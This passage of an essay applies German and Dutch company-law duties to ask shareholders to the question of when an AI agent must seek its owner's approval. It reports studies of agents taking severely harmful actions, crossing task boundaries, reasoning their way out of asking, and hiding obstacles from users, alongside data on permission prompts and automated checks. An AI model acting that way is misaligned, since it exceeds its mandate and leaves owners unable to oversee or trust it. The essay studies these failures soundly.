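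| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the boundary in the programming job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 (newer) | 31 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (newer) | 33 per cent | 0 per cent |

The programming results are more relevant to everyday work. They suggest that the weakness also occurs outside hacking exercises, and that a developer can reduce it. The rates for the hacking exercise are harder to interpret because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the two newer models did serious harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true.

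### Missed questions and needless ones

These experiments record whether a model did something it shouldn't have. A model that asked about every file would get a perfect score, although nobody would want to use it. A fuller test would count both the questions an agent should have asked but didn't and the unnecessary ones it asked.

Anthropic reports that it trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some impossible tasks, on which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second version's training left out these tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic's employees found it much more usable, and the company chose it.

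Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. It does not blame the penalty for asking questions. But because it made both changes at once, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

After Holzmüller, fear of liability led German boards to hold too many shareholder votes. AI developers have the opposite incentive, to make agents ask too rarely, because they hear from users about needless questions every day, while an agent's failure to ask a necessary question may go unnoticed for months.

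OpenAI presents its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, as better at distinguishing routine gaps from questions whose answers could change the outcome. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills the gaps from context and asks the questions. In Codex, it can continue with other work while it waits. If no answer comes, it makes reasonable assumptions where appropriate but holds back on consequential decisions. This would be a sensible way to handle silence, but it is OpenAI's description of its own product, not a measurement.

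OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure doesn't measure how often the models asked. Astra may have asked more often, or it may just have avoided more bad actions without asking anyone.

An agent that doesn't ask can at least report what went wrong, but later models got worse at this in some tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that these models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce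 them.

A missing file can be the first sign that the user's instructions no longer fit the facts. If the agent works around the missing file without saying so, the user has no reason to check what the agent did instead, just as Biofrontera's shareholders had no reason to look for an authorisation that nobody had announced. But the finding concerns what the models reported about obstacles, so it does not show that they were less likely to ask before a serious step.

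### What people approve

When an agent does ask, the user may say yes too easily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests to take a single action. That alone does not prove that users are careless, since most of the actions are probably harmless.

To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers did not know what the study was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which an automated check decides in place of the user. The published totals imply these results:

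| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89 per cent. The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17 per cent early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

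People may be more careful with their own projects than these testers were with a practice one, so the true figure for users could be higher. The experiment also does not show how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that people tire of confirming actions but points out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

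Evidence from real sessions is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But Anthropic did not assign users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

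Users seem to pay more attention to larger questions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but the rate would probably not be this high unless many users read the plans. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission request may show only a line of code whose purpose is unclear.

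Many users also choose not to be asked. In June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allowed some commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

### How often agents pause

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the summary that CFA UK reproduces. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, so they seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems.

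Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the most common reasons the agent paused: to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases), to get information needed to diagnose a problem (21 per cent) and to clarify a vague request (13 per cent). These are mainly questions about how to do the job, but a choice between approaches can still hide a fundamental matter, such as who will control a firm's customer database after a move to a cheaper provider.

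The study counts the questions Claude Code asked but cannot show how many it should have asked and didn't, and a high count might include many that users found pointless. The growth in automatic approval may not mean that users came to trust the agent more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, so some users may only have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

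Those defaults changed on 14 August 2026, when new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans began opening in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. By default, new users on these plans do not approve each action, so more depends on whether the agent, or the automated check, stops at the right moment.

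## Writing a Holzmüller clause for an AI agent

Ahorn, an invented firm with six employees, sells kitchenware through its own website. An AI agent runs the shop, and the owner has told it to "improve operations". The agent plans to move the customer database and 80 per cent of the orders to an outside sales platform, which would cost €20,000 a year less than the website. The platform charges no entry fee but takes a commission on each sale. It can change the commission with a month's notice, and customers who buy there have their accounts with the platform.

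Only large orders from restaurants stay behind, so the plan moves €600,000 of Ahorn's €1 million in yearly revenue. If the platform later raises its commission by five percentage points, Ahorn pays €30,000 a year more on these sales, which turns the saving into a loss of €10,000. Ahorn could leave the platform, but it would have to win back its customers one by one.

Most owners would want to hear about this plan before the agent carries it out. It is hard to write an instruction that makes the agent ask about the platform but not about every discount code.

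### What a general standard costs

Legal economists distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. According to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas courts decide what a standard requires afterwards, when they apply it to what people did. In this sense, a closed list consists of rules, and the Holzmüller duty is a standard.

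A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to study the matter beforehand. It is then easier to apply, because with a standard people have to work out what it requires in each case. Which one takes less work overall depends largely on how often the question comes up.

Suppose Ahorn's owner needs 180 minutes to work out a rule on outside platforms, and the agent's supervisor then needs one minute to apply it to each case. A general standard needs no such preparation, but each case takes ten minutes. The rule saves nine minutes per case, so it makes up the preparation time after 20 cases. There may be 20 refunds in a week. A move to an outside platform may come up once in five years, and so may a hundred other events the owner could imagine. Writing rules for all of them would take about 300 hours, and most would never apply.

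Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question from its timing. A list extended from four entries to 40 is more detailed but still covers only what the owner has thought of. Rules also cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. A spending limit of €500 stops the agent from buying boxes for €510 but does not stop it from joining a platform that charges no entry fee.

People also find a written rule easier to follow than a standard that a court will fill in later, and German boards complained about this after 1982. This is less of a problem for a duty to ask, because the agent only has to notice that a matter may be serious. The owner can then decide before the agent acts.

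### Instructions as incomplete contracts

The words "improve operations" leave nearly everything open. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare this problem with contracts between people. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify the intended behaviour in every situation, and they note that human contracts usually are, perhaps necessarily. The designers of an AI system face a similar gap between the goal they write into it and what the people it affects value.

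Contracts between people work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps from the surrounding law and customs. A human shop manager with the same brief would know not to give away the customer list, even if nobody had mentioned it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on how to build AI systems that can do the same.

They described the goal of an AI system as a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. Ahorn's agent has instructions in ordinary language, which are even closer to a contract. But the comparison does not settle whether the agent should fill a gap with its best guess or ask the owner.

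Under American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an agent's authority depends mostly on the agent's reasonable judgment. An agent may do what the principal's words designate or imply, and anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, illustrates the limits. An agent asked to drive a package across the country may buy petrol for the principal. An agent asked to buy rare gaming books may sign a purchase contract, but not one with a clause that sends the buyer's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. In a 2018 case, a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form.

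Ahorn's agent could make the same mistake with the platform's terms. Even if selling through a platform is incidental to improving operations, the owner has hardly authorised a clause that lets the platform advertise competitors' pans to Ahorn's customers.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of agency law, authority also ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. If the platform doubled its commission halfway through the move, the owner's earlier approval would no longer cover the rest of it.

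The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so it does not govern software directly. It is also less strict than Holzmüller, because an agent who reasonably believes that the principal wants something may do it without asking. A German board must hold the vote even if it rightly expects the shareholders to agree. The stricter duty suits Ahorn better, since an AI agent may be confident and wrong, and the owner may want to attach conditions to its approval.

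### The Dutch general clause

The Netherlands has had a written catch-all since 2004. Article 2:107a of its Civil Code requires the management board of a public company to obtain the general meeting's approval for decisions on "an important change in the identity or character of the company or the enterprise". The article then names three decisions that need approval in any case:

- the transfer of practically the whole business to a third party
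- the start or end of a lasting cooperation with another company, if it has far-reaching significance
- the purchase or sale of a shareholding worth at least a third of the company's assets

The examples give a board some idea of how serious a change must be to require approval. The one-third figure is far below the German threshold, and it applies to purchases and sales, which German courts have been reluctant to include. According to Nolden and colleagues, a simple majority is normally enough.

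The duty has internal effect, as in Germany, but here the statute itself provides for it. The article's second paragraph, in Stibbe's *Boek 2 BW aangepast door Voorontwerp Modernisering NV-Recht en evenwichtiger man/vrouw verhouding* (2020), preserves the board's power to bind the company even without approval. If the company has a works council, which represents the employees, the board must also let the council give an opinion before the shareholders vote.

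The one-third figure looks simpler than it is. De Groot and Verdoes (2019), in *Het goedkeuringsrecht voor deelnemingen in art. 2:107a (en 2:164/274) BW*, trace how Dutch committees and lawmakers kept changing the yardstick for buying into another company. The first three versions concerned approval by the supervisory board:

| Year | Source | When the board needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Committee proposal | For at least a quarter of the other company's capital, however small that company was |
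| 1969 | Advice of the Social and Economic Council | For the same stake, but only if the other company's assets exceeded 15 per cent of the group's |
| 1971 | Statute | For a stake worth at least a quarter of the buyer's equity |
| 2004 | Article 2:107a | For a stake worth at least a third of the buyer's assets |

The drafters of the 1971 statute rejected total assets as a measure because the figure depends on accidents such as how much stock a company holds. In 2004 the government chose total assets because it thought they gave a good picture of what the business was worth. De Groot and Verdoes call the result a hodgepodge of yardsticks, most of them given without reasons.

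The current version also compares a subsidiary's price, which reflects its debts, with the group's gross assets. Suppose a group with assets of €1 billion sells a subsidiary for €60 million, and the subsidiary has assets of €400 million and debts of €340 million. The price is 6 per cent of the group's assets, but 40 per cent of those assets leave with the subsidiary. In 2016 the Dutch shareholders' association VEB told the drug company Mylan that its attempt to take over the Swedish firm Meda needed a shareholder vote, but Mylan read the same provision as not requiring one.

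The figure covers only shareholdings. It doesn't cover a company's direct purchase of another's factories and patents, though the article's general wording may still apply.

### ABN AMRO, 2007

A Dutch takeover battle soon raised the question of whether shareholders had a say beyond article 2:107a. In 2007 the British bank Barclays bid €36.25 a share for its Dutch rival ABN AMRO, while a consortium led by Royal Bank of Scotland indicated that it would pay €39 (VEB, 2024). When ABN AMRO announced the Barclays bid, it also said it had sold its American subsidiary LaSalle to Bank of America for $21 billion. Royal Bank of Scotland seemed to want LaSalle most, so the sale threatened the higher offer.

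VEB went to court to get the shareholders a vote. ABN AMRO argued that the deal was too small to need one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dutch court stops Amros plan to sell LaSalle Bank* (2007). On 3 May the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam, froze the sale pending shareholder approval. The judges objected to the sale only because of its connection with the two bids, as Curacao Law's *THE ABN AMRO BANK CASE REVISITED* explains. They relied on a general duty of reasonableness and fairness and used article 2:107a as an analogy, without deciding whether it applied directly.

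The Attorney-General, who advises the Dutch Supreme Court, recommended reversing the decision. He thought judges could create such an approval right only in very special circumstances and based on a widely accepted legal conviction, according to Curacao Law's *ADVICE ATTORNEY-GENERAL IN ABN AMRO BANK CASE*. The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 13 July. Frielink (2007) reports in *SUPREME COURT DECISION IN ABN AMRO BANK (LASALLE) CASE* that the court held the board did not have to ask shareholders just because they wanted the highest possible price. The sale was also definite by then, and the court took the interests of Bank of America and Barclays into account.

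In 1982 the German court filled a gap in its statute, whereas the Dutch court had a recent general clause to apply and did not add to it. Similarly, an AI agent given a written clause may treat anything outside it as permitted.

The dispute also shows that a decision can be important for reasons a percentage doesn't measure. Suppose Ahorn's owner is negotiating to sell the shop to a buyer who mainly wants the customer list. If the agent gives even part of the list to a platform, the sale may fall through. The Enterprise Chamber's approach would cover this case. The main objection to that approach is weaker here, because if the agent asks before it accepts the platform's terms, no outsider has a contract to rely on. But the agent can take the negotiations into account only if it knows about them.

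### The shop under four tests

Ahorn's closed list requires the agent to ask before it spends more than €500, deletes customer records, cuts a price by more than 20 per cent or refunds more than €200. The plan involves none of these. It costs nothing up front, and the agent copies the customer records without deleting them.

Under the 1982 test, the agent must consider whether the decision affects the owner's rights and finances so deeply that the agent cannot reasonably assume it may decide alone. The plan moves the core of the business and changes how the shop works. The instruction to improve operations is even vaguer than the clause that the timber company's shareholders adopted in 1972, so it does not count as consent. The agent must therefore ask the owner, but it will only recognize this if it thinks to apply the test.

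Under the 2004 test, a measure must be of the right kind and large enough. A contract with an outside platform is not strictly a transfer to a subsidiary, so the test of kind has to be adapted. For an AI agent, it can be whether the measure takes away decisions the owner could make before. Ahorn's owner will lose such decisions, because the platform will control the customer accounts and the commission. The size test gives no clear answer, because the plan moves 80 per cent of the orders and all 25,000 customer records, but only 60 per cent of the revenue and, let us suppose, 45 per cent of the profit.

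The Dutch clause fits the plan better than either German test. Ahorn would be entering a lasting cooperation with far-reaching significance, and it would change from a shop with its own customers into one of many sellers on someone else's marketplace. The one-third figure does not apply, because Ahorn is not buying or selling shares.

The results change if the agent moves the whole database but only 30 per cent of the orders, or if it moves the 80 per cent in ten steps:

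| Test | 80 per cent at once | 30 per cent at once | Ten steps of 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | No question | No question | No question |
| 1982 test | Question | Probably a question, because all the customer records move | Question only if the agent sees the steps as one decision |
| 2004 test | Depends on the yardstick | No question, unless customer records are the yardstick | No question if the agent measures each step separately |
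| Dutch clause | Question | Uncertain | Uncertain |

At 30 per cent, the move is about as large as the one the German court considered far too small in Gelatine I. It would also fall just short of the Dutch figure of a third if Ahorn applied that to orders. But the owner's loss does not shrink in proportion, because the platform still receives every customer record.

Whether the ten steps reach a threshold depends on how they are counted. Each step moves 8 per cent of the original orders, so no single step comes near any of the thresholds. Comparing each step with the orders still on the website does not help. Before the last step, 28 per cent of the original orders remain there, and the step moves 8 of those 28 points, or 29 per cent, which is still less than a third.

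If the agent adds up the steps, a one-third threshold makes it ask before the fifth step, when 32 per cent of the orders have already gone. A 75 per cent threshold makes it ask before the tenth, when 72 per cent have gone, which is too late to be much use. Only a rule that measures the whole plan makes it ask before the first step.

But the agent may not have a plan. It might move one group of products because the platform is cheap, see that sales hold up, and move another group the next month. Ahorn then also needs a running total, with a much lower threshold.

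### Drafting the clause

Ahorn's clause should use loss of control as its main trigger, because size alone is a poor one. Rewriting every product description affects the entire catalogue, but the owner can restore the old text in an hour. A minimum size is still useful, because otherwise the agent would have to ask before signing a yearly contract with a courier for a few parcels.

The clause should use several measures and go by whichever gives the highest figure. German commentators prefer to weigh all the figures together, which is fairer to a board but leaves it unsure whether it needs shareholder approval. Using the highest figure will lead to some needless questions, but each takes Ahorn's owner only a few minutes to answer, whereas a board would have to call a general meeting.

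The agent can take steps the owner can easily reverse and report them later, but it needs approval before taking any others. The report must reach the owner, because an entry in a log that nobody reads would leave the owner as uninformed as the shareholders in the Cologne case.

The agent's question must give the principal enough information to decide. Agency law has a useful rule for conflicts of interest. According to the American Law Institute, an agent who wants the principal's consent must disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work. A request for permission to "connect a sales channel" would not meet the disclosure requirement, because it omits who will control the customer accounts.

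These choices lead to the following clause:

1. The agent asks the owner before any step that gives someone else, or the agent itself, lasting control over something the shop depends on. Control is lasting if the owner could not take it back alone within seven days.
2. The agent need not ask if the step affects less than 10 per cent of orders, revenue, profit and customer records alike.
3. If the step belongs to a plan, the agent measures the whole plan and asks before the first step. Otherwise it adds up all similar steps from the past twelve months, including those of other agents.
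4. Whatever the size, the agent asks if the step could close off a choice that it knows the owner is considering.
5. A general instruction is not approval. The agent explains what will change, who will control it, what it could cost and how to undo it.
6. If the owner does not answer, the agent does not take the step. It continues with other work.
7. The agent sends the owner a short monthly report on smaller steps of this kind.

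The clause applies to both the 80 per cent and the 30 per cent version, because all the customer records move in each. If the agent plans ten steps, it asks before the first. If it has no plan and moves the customer records bit by bit along with the orders, it takes the first step of 8 per cent without asking, then asks before the second. To keep a running total, the agent needs a record that lasts beyond a single session, since an agent that starts afresh each day cannot add up what it did last month.

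The agent can do most ordinary work without asking the owner. It can retake all the product photographs, or move the website to a new host under an account that the owner controls. Changing the payment provider is harder to classify. Outsiders handle the payments before and after the change, so the owner may have no less control, as with a transfer between two subsidiaries on the same level. Read literally, the clause still requires the agent to ask if Ahorn cannot end the new contract within a week. Asking is unnecessary if the terms are similar, but valuable if the new provider may withhold payments for a month.

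Such examples can't prove that an agent would follow the clause. The agent's supplier could test this in a simulated shop by mixing the platform plans with several hundred routine tasks and counting how often the agent fails to ask when it should and how often it asks unnecessarily.

### Who answers for a breach

A German board that fails to ask its shareholders may have to pay damages. An AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so Ahorn bears the loss unless its contract with the supplier provides otherwise. Ahorn may also be bound by the contract with the platform. American agency law can bind a principal to an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent had authority. If Ahorn gives its agent a company login and lets it sign contracts with other suppliers, the platform may well reasonably believe that the agent had authority.

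A duty with only internal effect would therefore give Ahorn little protection. The owner can protect it better by keeping the password for bulk exports and new contracts. Software can detect an attempt to export 25,000 records, even though it cannot determine whether a decision is fundamental. The owner then learns of the attempt even if the agent has overlooked the clause.

Ahorn could also ask the supplier to accept liability for questions the agent should have asked but didn't. The supplier would then have a reason to train the agent to ask, much as liability gives board members a reason to hold a vote. The supplier might train the agent to ask too much, but it would lose customers if the questions became a nuisance. German board members lose nothing comparable when they call an unnecessary meeting.

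### Where the analogy fails

The German duty is rare partly because asking is so expensive. Asking is worthwhile if

*p × L > c*,

where *p* is the chance that the principal would refuse, *L* is the loss that a refusal would prevent, and *c* is the cost of asking. Suppose the chance of a refusal is 5 per cent. If a general meeting costs €10 million, the possible loss must exceed €200 million before a vote pays for itself. If a question takes two minutes of the owner's time, worth €2, the possible loss only has to exceed €40.

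This favours a much lower threshold for agents, but they also act far more often than boards. If Ahorn's agent takes 10,000 actions a month and asks about 1 per cent of them, the owner must spend more than three hours answering 100 questions. The owner's loss of attention may matter more than the time, since Anthropic's paid testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests.

The two differences affect separate parts of the clause, so they do not simply cancel out. The ease of asking a single question is a reason to set the size threshold at 10 per cent rather than 80. The agent also takes a large number of actions, which is a reason to define the relevant kind of decision narrowly, so that most of them never have to be measured against the threshold.

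The formula should guide the person who writes the clause, not the agent. An agent that estimates the chance of a refusal can talk itself out of asking, as one of Anthropic's models did when it lowered its estimate of possible harm after a challenge. The agent is more likely to judge correctly whether Ahorn could get its customer accounts back without the platform's help.

An agent also lacks the fear of liability that made German boards ask for approval too often. It already tends to act without asking, so warnings against needless questions may make it ask even less.

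The three-quarters majority protects minorities, so a firm with one owner doesn't need it. But if Ahorn belonged to two equal partners who disagreed about the platform, the agent could get approval by asking whichever partner was more likely to agree. The clause would therefore have to require both partners' consent. It would also have to rule out approval by employees who merely have access to the chat. Ahorn's customers have an interest in their data too, but no vote, so data-protection law has to protect them.

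An often overlooked difference is that Ahorn's owner can give the agent orders at any time. The German court kept the duty to ask shareholders narrow to protect the board's independence from them. The agent has no such legal independence, so having to ask the owner doesn't reduce it.

In this respect, the GmbH is a better model than the stock corporation. Its shareholders can instruct the managing director, who must still ask them before selling all the company's assets. According to Nolden and colleagues, Dutch private companies may have a similar duty under case law when they sell all or nearly all their assets. These duties show that a duty to ask is useful even when the owner can give instructions, because the owner cannot forbid a plan they have not heard of.

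### The case for lists alone

One argument for a list over a catch-all clause is that today's agents are good at following stated limits. In Anthropic's experiments on its hacking incidents, an express prohibition stopped the model completely. A Holzmüller clause relies on the agent noticing that something unusual is happening, which the agents in those incidents mostly failed to do.

Software can also enforce a list, and anyone can check afterwards whether the agent kept to the limits. With a general clause, the owner and the supplier may argue for months about whether a change was fundamental. An owner who relies on the clause may also watch the agent less closely, and would then be worse off than without the clause.

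Ahorn's owner can add an entry to the list in a minute, whereas parliament changes lists slowly, which is the main argument against them in company law. A supplier with 10,000 similar customers can also learn from an accident in one shop and update the list for all of them. On the earlier figures, the three hours needed to write a rule about platforms would come to about one second per shop. Even rules for rare events would then take little time per shop, which weakens the economic case for a standard.

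A well-written list also doesn't have to name legal forms the way the Stock Corporation Act does. It could require approval for every new contract, every bulk export and every change in who holds an account. These entries would have covered Ahorn's plan without referring to its importance. The owner could go further and list only what the agent may do, like the agreed scope in OpenAI's rules. If its entries are narrow, such a list needs no catch-all.

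These are strong arguments, and a firm that can have only one of the two should choose the list. But they do not address harm that results from a series of permitted steps. Suppose Ahorn has approved the platform for clearance sales, and its list lets the agent choose which products to offer there. The agent can then move one product after another without a new contract, a bulk export or a change of account. Customers follow the products and open accounts with the platform, until most of Ahorn's business depends on a company that can raise its commission at a month's notice. The owner could cap the share of orders going through outside platforms, but only after thinking of this danger. A general clause with a running total gives the agent a reason to ask even if the owner has not foreseen the problem.
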